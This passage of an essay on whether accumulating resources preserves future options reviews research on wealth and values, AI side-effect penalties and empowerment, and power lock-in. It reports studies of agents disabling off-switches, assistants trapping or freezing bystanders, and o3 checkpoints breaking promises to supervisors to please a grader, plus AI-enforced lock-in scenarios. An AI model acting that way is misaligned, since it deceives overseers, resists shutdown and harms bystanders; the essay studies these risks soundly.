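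Earning money may persuade people that they and others deserve what they have. Or people who already think that way may go on to earn more, or may have grown up in families that taught them both these opinions and the habits that help people earn more. The researchers also compared twins, who grow up in the same home and share many or all of their genes. A given difference in income or wealth went with a much smaller difference in opinion between twins than between unrelated people, but for several opinions the link remained even between identical twins. Shared background therefore explains a good part of the pattern, but earning money may also change people's opinions.

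How people earn money may also affect their values. In *Markets and morality*, Chen and Reinhart (2025) randomly assigned workers in several countries to different pay arrangements. In the poorer countries, paying workers according to how they ranked against one another strengthened their commitment to moral rules, as opposed to judging acts by their results, especially where outsiders were concerned. Many critics of markets would have expected the opposite. The finding is mildly encouraging for restraint values, which often take the form of rules.

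People also judge a fortune by its source. In a Chinese survey experiment, *Not My Money to Touch* (2023), participants thought a self-made entrepreneur's wealth was far fairer than a lottery win. They rated the typical ways of getting rich during China's move to a market economy about as fair as a lottery, and corruption as much less fair. If people judge their own gains the same way, a council that has worked for ten years to secure a valley will probably feel more entitled to it than one that inherited it. But people can also feel entitled to what they gain by luck. Brännlund and colleagues infer this from married lottery winners in Sweden, who kept most of the prize for themselves and cut their working hours by more than their spouses did.

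### Wealth, power and bad behavior

Many people believe that wealth and power make people selfish, whatever their politics. The best-known evidence is *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff et al., 2012), which describes seven studies. In two, upper-class people were more likely to break the law while driving. In others, they were more likely to make unethical decisions in the laboratory.

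This work has not replicated well. In *Social status and unethical behavior* (2023), Jung and colleagues repeated the two field studies with adequate samples and a preregistered plan, and found no such relationship. FORRT's record of replications lists three attempts to reproduce the original findings, of which two failed and one had mixed results. *Having less, giving more* reports two replications of the related finding that richer people are less generous, and concludes that the original results may apply much less widely than people had supposed.

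Class also isn't the same as wealth, and none of these studies changed how much wealth anyone had. Lotteries do, so they are again more informative. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) matched lottery winners in Sweden and the United States to records of convictions and imprisonment, and detected no effect of winning in either country. Poor people commit more recorded crime on average, but money by itself does not seem to make people more or less law-abiding.

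The evidence on power is more mixed. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the field, cites David Kipnis's 1972 work for the view that power usually gives people a sense of entitlement, but adds that the consequences are not always bad. In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues put people in charge of either one follower or three and let them divide real money between themselves and those followers. Leaders with three followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way than leaders with one.

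DeCelles and colleagues argue in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) that power lets people act on the character they already have. They surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment, measuring moral identity, which is how far people see being moral as part of who they are. Power was associated with more selfishness among people whose moral identity was weak and less among those whose moral identity was strong.

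That would leave premise 4 true in one sense, since the holder's values would not have changed. But it makes the choice of holder more important. A council of conscientious people might become more careful with the valley as its power grew, while a council of opportunists might become less careful. If competition had already selected for opportunists, power would only bring out the opportunism they already had. Having three followers and a small sum to share for an afternoon in a laboratory is also very different from holding office for ten years with nobody able to remove you. These experiments show that power can affect behavior quickly, but they can't show what it does to someone's values over a career.

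### Learning or distortion

Option preservation is meant to leave room for people to change their minds, so a change of mind is not a fault in itself. Owning or managing something can also give them better information about it. After ten years in the valley, the council will know how good the soil is and what it costs to keep loggers out. If it then decides in favor of farms, the reason may be what it has learned, that its members have bought land along the new road, or both.

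Di Tella and colleagues tried to determine whether squatters had learned their beliefs from information and experience or had adopted beliefs that suited their situation. Squatters with and without land titles lived side by side, had the same access to phones and television, and talked to their neighbors equally often, so they presumably had much the same information. The occupation had also succeeded only because the families acted together. If the squatters had learned from that experience, those who received titles should have been the most convinced that people need a group to succeed, because they had gained the most from collective action. They were the least convinced, so the economists lean towards the second explanation.

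Their argument is good but not conclusive. Someone with a secure title can improve a house or plan for the future without the neighbors' help, so it may have become true for that person that one can succeed alone. And squatters whose cases had been stuck in court for twenty years may have had better grounds for distrusting people than those who had received what the province promised.

A housing lottery in Ethiopia provides cleaner evidence. In *Does wealth reduce support for redistribution?* (2023), Andersen and colleagues found that winners and losers had similar general attitudes to inequality, but winners were less willing to tax homeowners. Winners were also less likely to say that luck explains economic success. Luck had made them richer, so this belief is hard to explain as a lesson from experience, and the researchers call it a self-serving bias. But part of the difference might come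 from the losers, who could have come to overrate luck after missing out.

The English trading experiment doesn't fit either explanation neatly. A person with £50 in shares has almost no financial reason to change their politics, and even less a year after the trading ended. The traders also became more confident that ordinary people can invest successfully, which they might have learned. But people who traded the same market with pretend money could have learned the same things, yet showed no detectable change. Having a stake seems to matter. It may make people pay attention or make them want to think well of what they are doing, but the experiment can't show which.

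First-hand experience can inform people. *Reality versus propaganda in the formation of beliefs about privatization* describes a study in Argentina, where a privatized water company had connected some households but not others. People who had seen the company's investments rated the privatization 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale. Exposure to government propaganda against privatization almost canceled the difference, though it had less influence on those who had seen the investments. The people who knew most about the investments had also gained water from them, so their views may partly reflect that benefit.

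Nearly all this research has the same difficulty, because people who gain something usually learn about it and benefit from it at the same time. Without a separate test of which one changed their opinion, readers can call the change learning or bias depending on whether they approve of it. Supporters of peace talks would say that the Israeli traders had come to understand something, while Likud supporters would say that their stake in the market had biased them.

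Even genuine learning can be one-sided, because the decision to gather resources determines which kind of knowledge people get. The council will learn a great deal about running a valley and very little about what it would have been like to leave it alone. If Kis's ascetic saved his money, he would learn what it is like to have savings and lose touch with the life he had given up.

### From households to civilizations

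A survey of Swedish scratch-card winners offers limited evidence about the future of humanity, partly because the prizes are modest. Spread over twenty years, $100,000 comes to about $6,000 a year, which moves a Swedish household up the income distribution by less than a tenth. Nobody knows whether the small effects of such sums would grow in proportion or level off if the gain were a thousand times larger.

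These studies also miss some of the changes that would matter most to a civilization, because each compares people who received something with people around them who did not. If the arrival of land titles had changed the whole neighborhood's outlook, both groups would have changed together and the comparison would not have shown it. Schwartz's socialist objected to a society organized around wealth, and a study in which a few people become richer while their society stays the same cannot test that objection.

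Another problem is that the Swedish survey took place at most 22 years after a prize, and the winners were adults. Brännlund and colleagues cite research suggesting that people form their political outlook in adolescence and seldom change it much afterwards. But a civilization's members change over generations, so the people who eventually decide what to do with its resources may have grown up with them. The same team found that winners' children were no more likely than others to vote or stand for office, but it did not ask them about their values.

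Given these limits, wealth and power could have much larger effects than any the studies found, but the studies don't prove that a rich civilization would abandon its earlier ideals. Judging by the evidence about individuals, the common idea that money transforms people looks exaggerated.

Small effects can still decide an outcome when it depends on a single choice. Suppose that 520 of a town's 1,000 voters want the valley to stay wild and 480 want farms. If ten years of managing the valley moved five voters in every hundred from wilderness to farms, about as many as moved in the Israeli experiment, the vote would be 470 for wilderness and 530 for farms. The town would choose farms even though most voters had kept their opinions.

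## Experiments with AI systems that preserve options

AI researchers have tried to build machines that protect or widen options without knowing which goals those options will serve. This work relies on much the same observation as the usefulness reply. The designer of such a machine has to specify which goals count, whose options matter and what to compare the results with, all of which a town council can leave vague.

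### A penalty for changing what is possible

Engineers often leave something out of the reward function they use to train an AI agent. A factory robot rewarded only for assembling widgets may break expensive equipment, and correcting the reward function afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. To limit such damage, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP) in *Conservative Agency*. They reasoned that broken equipment gets in the way of many goals, including the one the designers meant to specify, so an agent that stays able to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the intended one.

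An AUP agent has a main task and a list of auxiliary goals, which may be random. For each possible action, it works out how well it could then achieve each auxiliary goal, and compares this with how well it could achieve the goal after doing nothing for a step. The differences reduce its reward:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (sum of |Q(action) − Q(nothing)|) / (sum of Q(nothing))

Q is the highest total the agent can expect to score on an auxiliary goal, each sum runs over all the auxiliary goals, and the designers choose λ. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals and the agent could score 10 on each after doing nothing. An action that lowers one score to 4 and raises the other to 12 changes them by 6 and 2. Dividing the total change of 8 by the original total of 20 gives 0.4, so with λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues normally used, the action reduces the agent's reward by about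 0.27.

The formula penalizes gains as well as losses. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent that is about to be switched off from disabling the switch, which could greatly improve its prospects. Because it also penalizes gains, AUP is almost the opposite of the policy that the usefulness reply defends. An AUP agent keeps options open by changing its own abilities as little as it can, so it would have a reason not to claim the valley. It is more like Arrow and Fisher's decision-maker, who leaves the land undeveloped.

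Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds. In each, the agent could do a different kind of harm that its reward function didn't cover: wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase for a reward and then put it back in danger, or interfere with a pallet that was already moving. An ordinary agent did the first three. With 30 random auxiliary goals, the full version of AUP avoided all five. In a simpler version, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects.

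The agent's behavior depended heavily on the choice of baseline. When it compared its prospects with those in the starting state, it stopped the pallet, because it treated any change in the world as something to prevent. When it compared them with those in a world where it had never acted, it put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Sharadin's point about promoting a goal also applies to preserving options, since an agent can only preserve options relative to some baseline.

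*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns. The researchers also scored how much it disturbed green patterns, but hid this score from the agent. Its single auxiliary goal came from a network trained to compress random views of the game into one number.

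In the four tasks, the AUP agent caused about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% as much damage as an ordinary agent. It also earned more reward than the ordinary agent in the two tasks where it reduced damage most. A cruder kind of random goal worked well in only one task, and using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one gave surprisingly poor results. Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal can be enough because destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve.

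These results give premise 1 some support, at least in small artificial worlds. But the random goals in the grid worlds scored only the current state of the world. They could not include the goal of a preserver who wants a valley that nobody has ever taken, because that goal depends on the valley's history. In SafeLife, the researchers chose to count only harm to green cells, so the test couldn't detect harm to anything else.

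In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner presented AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and wrote that he had no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the original AUP method. The agent has to work out the best it could do on every auxiliary goal, designers have no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, and the method guarantees no bound on how often the agent will break the limits they intended.

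If λ is too high, the agent may do nothing useful. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could then achieve nothing else. With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal.

### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

AUP protects the agent's own abilities, so an agent could keep those steady while making somebody else helpless. Another line of research measures the person's abilities instead, using empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can bring about within a certain time. A person who can reach four rooms in that time has 2 bits of empowerment, and one who can reach eight has 3.

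In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) reported what was, to their knowledge, the first successful use of the idea to assist real people. They began with a simulated person trapped among blocks on a grid. A helper could move the blocks but was not told where the person wanted to go. One kind of helper estimated the goal from the person's movements, while the other acted to increase the person's empowerment.

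When the person started in the center and any square might be the goal, the inferring helper succeeded in 50% of trials and the empowering helper in 100%. The inferring helper sometimes guessed wrong and put a block on the real goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the helper no further clues. When the inferring helper had only two possible goals to consider, one of them correct, it also succeeded every time, and the person arrived in 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 with the empowering helper, which did not know the goal.

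Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. The researchers estimated empowerment roughly, by how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten random simulated flights. People landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot that earned a small bonus for higher empowerment, compared with 17% with an otherwise similar copilot without the bonus. The copilot with the bonus mostly steadied the craft, which made it easier for people to steer where they wanted.

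When Du and colleagues gave too much weight to the bonus for keeping options open, the copilot overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering. Landing limits where the craft can go next, so a large bonus rewards the copilot for preventing any landing, even though the pilot wanted the options only in order to use one of them.

This bias does not depend on the details of the game. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) says that perhaps the main risk of the approach is that it may conflict with a goal whose pursuit limits a person's ability to pursue other goals. Kis's ascetic has such a goal, as does a council member who wants to sign the valley over to a trust forever. An empowering assistant might well try to prevent the council member from signing.

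Even so, empowerment can be useful in ordinary work. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies it to coding assistants built on large language models. The method needs no human feedback, and in tests where another language model played the human programmer, it raised the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt. In a user study, programmers preferred the empowering assistant to a baseline.

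### Choosing which goals to count

Counting the situations a person can bring about says little about whether the person could achieve anything they might want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from possible goals instead. Their robot never tries to find out what anybody actually wants. It estimates the probability that a person could achieve each goal on a list, raises each probability to a power ζ, adds up the results and takes the logarithm:

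power in bits = log₂ of the sum of (probability of achieving each goal)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham set ζ at 2, so the probability of achieving each outcome is squared before the results are added up. This favors reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, can achieve each outcome with probability 1/2, so the squares add up to 1, or 0 bits.

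In a small, simple test, a door blocked a simulated person's way to a goal that the robot didn't know about. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, although nobody had rewarded it for any of these steps.

The measure treats every goal on the list equally. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) states this as an axiom called "Neutrality", under which swapping the labels of two goals does not change a person's power. But someone still has to write the list, and the choice of goals can determine which kind of power the robot provides.

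For example, the first agreement in Tarsney's argument lets the council rule out one outcome, and the second lets it favor one. Suppose the list of goals contains only the three single outcomes: farms, a reservoir and wilderness. The council can achieve each goal with probability 1/2 under the first agreement and 3/5 under the second. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.75 for the first agreement and 1.08 for the second, so the robot should prefer the second.

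The list could also include three broader goals, such as "either farms or wilderness". The council can achieve each of these for certain by ruling out the remaining outcome, but only with probability 4/5 by favoring one of the two outcomes that satisfy it. The sum is then 3.75 for the power to rule an outcome out and 3.00 for the power to favor one, so the robot should prefer the power to rule one out. Both lists are neutral between farms, the reservoir and wilderness, but the original list leads the robot to prefer the power that the hard-to-please council member needs, while the longer list leads it to prefer the one that the easily pleased member needs.

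Heitzig and Potham warn that a poor choice of potential goals could lead to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach. They also acknowledge that the other settings are normative. One setting determines how much weight the robot gives to equality. At the value they chose in 2025, taking away a person's last choice between two options can't be offset by any gain to one other person who already has at least as much choice. This protection comes from a view about fairness rather than from the usefulness of options, though many people would welcome it.

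Their robot may also protect itself. In their analysis of a simple model with two buttons, it usually leaves a pause button working but disables one that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. This follows from the measure, since a robot that can open doors increases the number of goals people can achieve. A person's wish to live without such a robot counts as only one goal on the list, and other goals can easily outweigh it.

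### The person standing nearby

Much of this work considers one assistant and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, where a user and a bystander each pursued their own goals. They trained an assistant to help the user, without instructing it to help or harm the bystander. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions had less influence over what happened than they would have had with an assistant that moved at random.

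Yang and colleagues trained the assistant in two ways, either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. The assistant had different abilities in each group of 100 layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant empowers the user | Bystander disempowered when the assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
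| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them toward the bystander's goal and then stayed on top of the goal. Another narrowed a passage and stood in the gap. Some left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user. The goal-inferring assistant that could freeze people did so repeatedly when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise.

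The table's results are partly encouraging for designs that preserve options, since with the strongest assistants, empowering the user harmed bystanders far less often than inferring the user's goal did. The figures also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. Random movements may free a trapped bystander by luck, so a helper that leaves the bystander trapped counts as disempowering them, even though they might have lost nothing compared with having no assistant. The simulated bystanders also couldn't adapt or fight back, unlike the council's neighbors.

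But a helper increased one person's options while reducing another's, without malice or any dispute over the user's values. When the council claims the valley, the neighboring town is in the same position as the bystander. The council may be fair to all the goals its own citizens might adopt, but it leaves the neighbors out of its calculation.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less. The researchers gave both people equal weight, and note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

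### What training for ability can add

All these designs assume that the helper will pursue the objective its designers chose. Premise 4 similarly assumes that gathering resources will not distort the later choices of the people who gather them. Recent work on language models shows that a process meant to build ability can also change what a system pursues.

Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding outputs that a scoring process, called a grader, rates highly. The model may learn to do the tasks as its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell the two apart by watching the model's behavior.

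Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while the leaders of OpenAI, which made the model, wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task.

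They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought would earn a high score.

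Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless matters of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others, and the researchers can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents affected the results. They checked several other explanations, including the later models' greater ability to absorb the documents, but none adequately explained the change.

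The test can't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek it for its own sake, or to avoid modification or keep its options open. If approval is only a means, the model would itself be preserving options in a way, by pleasing the grader now so that it could pursue something else later.

Training can also spread traits that nobody rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of an action, but some actions also had an irrelevant trait. Training made the trait more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. Reward-seeking may spread more directly, because following the grader's preferences earns high scores in many different environments. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect further reinforcement learning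 to make models more likely to discover and rely on it. If they are right, training may instill a strategy because it helps with almost any task, whether or not the designers wanted it.

These experiments offer only an analogy to how people accumulate resources. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model according to its scores, whereas people can notice how a job is changing them, argue about it and resign. But selection can work on people in a similar way. If the council promotes the wardens who secure the most land, and ruthless wardens secure more of it, ruthless people will end up running the valley even though nobody meant to promote ruthlessness. The experiments don't show how strong that effect would be in a town.

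They are more relevant to a council that hands the work to an AI system. If the system has learned to seek reward, it may look after the valley as instructed as long as the council checks its work and rewards good care. Ten years of excellent reports would then be little evidence of what the system would do once it controlled so much that nobody could usefully score it.

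## Who would be left to reflect

Even if holding resources never changed anyone's values, premise 4 could fail if the resources changed hands. A council that claims the valley and promises to think for ten years may lose an election, a war or the loyalty of its own wardens before then. Whoever then controls the valley will make the choice, and they may have no interest in reflecting first.

### An option in the wrong hands

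Some people are unsure whether humanity's future will be good but still want to prevent extinction, because it would leave nobody to make later choices. If humanity survives, later generations can stay at home if they find that settling space would do more harm than good. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the value of this option. They conclude that it adds fairly little to the case for preventing extinction, which they support for other reasons.

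The option is worth having only if the people in charge later would decide better than we could now. They might have better values, understand better what settling space would be like, or be more willing and able to act on moral reasons. But to hold back from space, they would have to do fairly well in all three respects, because they might need to give up large profits and stop every group from leaving. Such people would probably have settled space in a fairly humane way anyway. In the worst futures, the agents in charge are more likely to be indifferent or malicious, and they would decide worse than we could.

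Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conscientious council and an indifferent one are equally likely to end up with the valley. Development under the conscientious council is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2, and the council finds out in time to stop and get 0 instead of −2. Development under the indifferent council is worth −10, and that council never stops. The conscientious council's ability to stop raises the expected value from −4.5 to −4, a gain of 0.5. If the indifferent council also stopped, the gain would be 5.5. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model in which the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option was worth 0.07.

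*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* collects similar arguments. Lukas Gloor writes that most expected suffering comes from events passing a point of no return by accident, not from choices made after years of careful thought. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if settlers leave before humanity has reflected, the distances between them may make it hard to coordinate afterwards. Gloor still gives the option some weight, partly because our descendants will know more about the world.

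A commenter on the post objects that its title is too broad, since the argument concerns only extinction and there are other ways to preserve options. That is fair, but the same difficulty arises for anyone who stockpiles resources. A usurper could spend the council's savings on anything, whereas a seized hospital would still be hard to use for anything except medicine. Resources serve the values of whoever holds them, so the more goals a resource could serve, the more the outcome depends on who holds it.

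Another commenter thinks the argument from option value works best when the options are one's own. The commenter writes that it would be little comfort if machines intent on filling the universe with paperclips first reflected on whether to make them green or blue.

### How an early holder could stay in place

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that a bad holder's influence may not fade once AI is as capable as people. One might otherwise expect it to fade, because tyrants have always died.

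One reason is enforcement. A dominant government could train an AI system to uphold a constitution, put it in charge of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. As working copies learned and changed, the government could restart the original to check that their goals still matched its own. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way, if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do.

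The people in power may also not need successors. Digital minds don't age, and medicine might stop biological people from aging too. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, and designers will choose their preferences. A dictator might then never need secret police, because the citizens would sincerely love the regime. Something similar could happen in a free society if each generation made sure that the next one shared its morality. Young people would then no longer see what their elders had missed. Individuals might even edit themselves. A believer, for example, might choose an unshakeable faith along with the wish to keep it.

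Holders would also face fewer surprises, because once people had invented nearly everything they could, no new weapon would upset the balance of power. If space does favor defenders, the first owners of star systems could keep them indefinitely without ruling anyone else.

A holder doesn't need all of this at the start. A world government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. These are forecasts about technologies nobody has built yet, and he is not confident that any particular one will arrive.

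MacAskill's account of why holders would use such technologies is the biggest problem for the usefulness reply. "Whatever you value, it helps to continue to have power", he writes, and a holder might think it reckless to risk a fascist takeover by giving up power. A fascist would feel the same about liberal democracy. Premise 1 then becomes a reason never to give the resources up. The truer it is that power helps any goal, the less likely a holder is to hand over the choice when the time for reflection ends.

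### Measures for keeping the choice open

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes ways to prevent this, though it warns that some may turn out to be mistakes. To stop a small group from seizing power with AI, governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and could buy military AI from several suppliers. They could also delay space settlement, put expiry dates on major laws and slow AI development.

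Some of these measures involve gathering power. A country that wants to slow down without losing to a rival might first build a large lead, for example by restricting exports of computer chips. Forethought acknowledges that a single leader makes autocracy more likely, and prefers a leader whose power is divided internally, a coalition of democracies, or a project that includes the whole world.

The measures also favor some values over others, because they are meant to keep autocrats from dominating the future. That aim is easy to defend, but not on the grounds that resources help with almost any goal. Resources would help autocrats too, which is why the measures try to keep autocrats from getting them.

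### A place to stop on the way

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, suggests aiming for viatopia, a society that has not chosen its final destination but is well placed to end up close to the best future it could reach. Elsewhere he has described it as a state in which the risk of a permanent catastrophe is very low and many moral views can flourish. A society can improve its position and learn more about its options before it knows where it should end up.

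The proposal borrows directly from Rawls. MacAskill lists some "societal primary goods", such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war, which would benefit a society whatever future its people wanted. But he doesn't claim these are enough. He adds that people should be able and motivated to reflect, that better arguments should win out over time, and that nobody should be able to overturn these arrangements easily. This is a more modest position than the usefulness reply, since abundance is only one item on the list and the rest depends on how people make decisions.

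In a comment, David Mathers points out that MacAskill doesn't discuss concentrated power or wealth in the essay, though he discusses them at length in others. Mathers also asks why people who have been so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. Part of the answer may be that people, like the hikers, often find it easier to agree on the next step than on the destination. This helps less if one of them has already ruled out that step.

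In a footnote, MacAskill defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. An outcome here is the whole history of a society, so someone may hold that no future is near-best if a dictator brought it about. The definition is therefore compatible with caring about how the council got the valley.

The threshold of one half leaves less room for people who disagree completely. Suppose three council members each want a different use of the valley, scoring their own choice at 1 and the others at 0. If all three uses are equally likely, each member expects a score of 1/3, which is below the threshold. Changing the probabilities doesn't help, because three competing uses can't each have a chance of at least one half. The council can be a viatopia by everyone's standards only if its members find a way to share the valley, make a trade, or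 come to agree. This makes it important that reflection brings people closer together.

### Many holders instead of one

A defender of the usefulness reply could borrow from these proposals and set conditions on how people hold resources. The obvious condition is to have many holders, so that no single takeover decides everything.

Widely spread holdings may become concentrated. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 post, people in the scenario's epilogue receive claims on space and then sell them freely, so the rich of the 2030s end up owning most of the galaxies. The post compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few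 owners gained control within a decade.

The post would remedy this by forbidding anyone to sell, lease or borrow against their share. That would protect the poor, but a Franciscan who wanted to own nothing could only leave his galaxy unused. He could never stop owning it, because the law would rule out free disposal. The post also suggests allocating only the nearest thousand light-years now and leaving the rest for later rounds, so that people can correct mistakes. A commenter worries that people would clone themselves to win more in each round. The post's author replies that the rules could count clones as one person.

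*On owning galaxies* doubts that property rights will survive such an upheaval. Even if they do, free exchange doesn't make the initial division of property fair. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Toby Ord notes that an economy can be efficient in the economist's sense while one person does splendidly and 8 billion live in misery.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that dispersal has its own dangers, because among billions of independent settlements some are bound to go badly wrong. They might waste resources in a race to expand, create suffering on an enormous scale or, if physics allows it, destroy everyone else. Neighboring galaxies might not find out for millions of years, so punishment would come too late. The paper proposes putting a superintelligent guard on every departing spacecraft. The guard would be strong enough to overpower the colony but would enforce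 only a few universal rules and otherwise let people govern themselves.

Forethought concedes that this would lock in a legal code, that one flaw shared by all the guards could be disastrous, and that the surveillance would clash with some ideas of freedom and privacy. Its researchers would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards would follow the rules. The rules are also contestable. According to the space plan that accompanies *AI 2040*, advanced AI may need to reflect a good deal to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery.

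Dispersal also favors pluralism, the view that it is good for people to live by different values. MacAskill compares viatopia to Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue their own ideals, members may leave, and nobody may impose an ideal on anyone else. A missionary who thinks everyone outside the faith is lost would not call this arrangement neutral, and neither would someone who thinks cruelty is just as bad in a galaxy that belongs to someone else.

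### Arrangements that expire

If the council's claim lasted only ten years, a mistake would matter less. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought gives Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a successful modern example. It began under interim agreements, with negotiations for permanent ones opening after five years. The permanent agreements took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

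Expiry dates are most useful when nobody knows the right answer yet, but they benefit some parties more than others. If the council's claim lapses, the valley becomes unclaimed again, which suits the preserver as long as the neighbors stay away. If a pact against claiming land lapses, the town with the most wardens benefits. And a council approaching escape velocity may be able to guarantee that it wins the vote on renewal.

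Expiry dates can't undo a road once it is built, and they rest on the view that people should keep their commitments open to revision. Few of us believe that about every commitment. Hardly anyone would want a ban on slavery to lapse every 20 years unless a majority renewed it, and the preserver may feel the same about protection for the last wild valley.

### A delay before anyone uses anything

Leaving the resources alone until people have reflected suits restraint values best, because it comes closest to Arrow and Fisher's advice. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if different groups rush to settle space without rules, agreeing on a period of reflection afterwards could become much harder.

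Someone has to be able to enforce the agreement, because the gains from breaking it could be extremely large. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that captured even a small part of the rest could outgrow everyone else without fighting them.

Delaying the use of resources also does little for people who fall behind in the meantime. A ten-year pact over the valley won't reassure the neighbors much if the council spends that time buying every bulldozer in the county. In a podcast that Forethought's *ForeWord* announced on 10 November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why the rocket company SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship is in service, and whether the country could then shut its rivals out of space. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a paper from the University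 of Cambridge, compares today's space companies to the East India Companies, which gained market power at a frontier where the law was unclear.

Waiting harms some people even if everyone waits honestly. The hospital's patron wants to treat people who are sick now, and some of them will die before the council finishes thinking. Saying that they should wait means weighing their interests against those of later people, and people with different values will do that differently.

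### A say for people who want no share

The remaining condition concerns people who refuse resources. MacAskill asks how an allocation of space should treat people who don't value owning distant star systems, and how many systems to leave as nature reserves, but says he has no good answers. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040* raises a similar question about people who might refuse any enhancement of their minds for a million years, which could be the best choice for them.

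A trustee could hold their share, but the friars could do little when their trustee changed its mind. It seems better to give everyone a vote on how humanity uses its resources, regardless of what they own. A friar could then defend his way of life without owning property, though a strict friar might think that a vote is also a form of power he should renounce.

A vote protects people only if enough others agree with them. The preserver who wants the whole cosmos left untouched would lose every time. A veto would protect her completely, but it would also let her stop everyone else from using anything. A compromise, such as a veto over certain places, requires deciding how much her objection should count.

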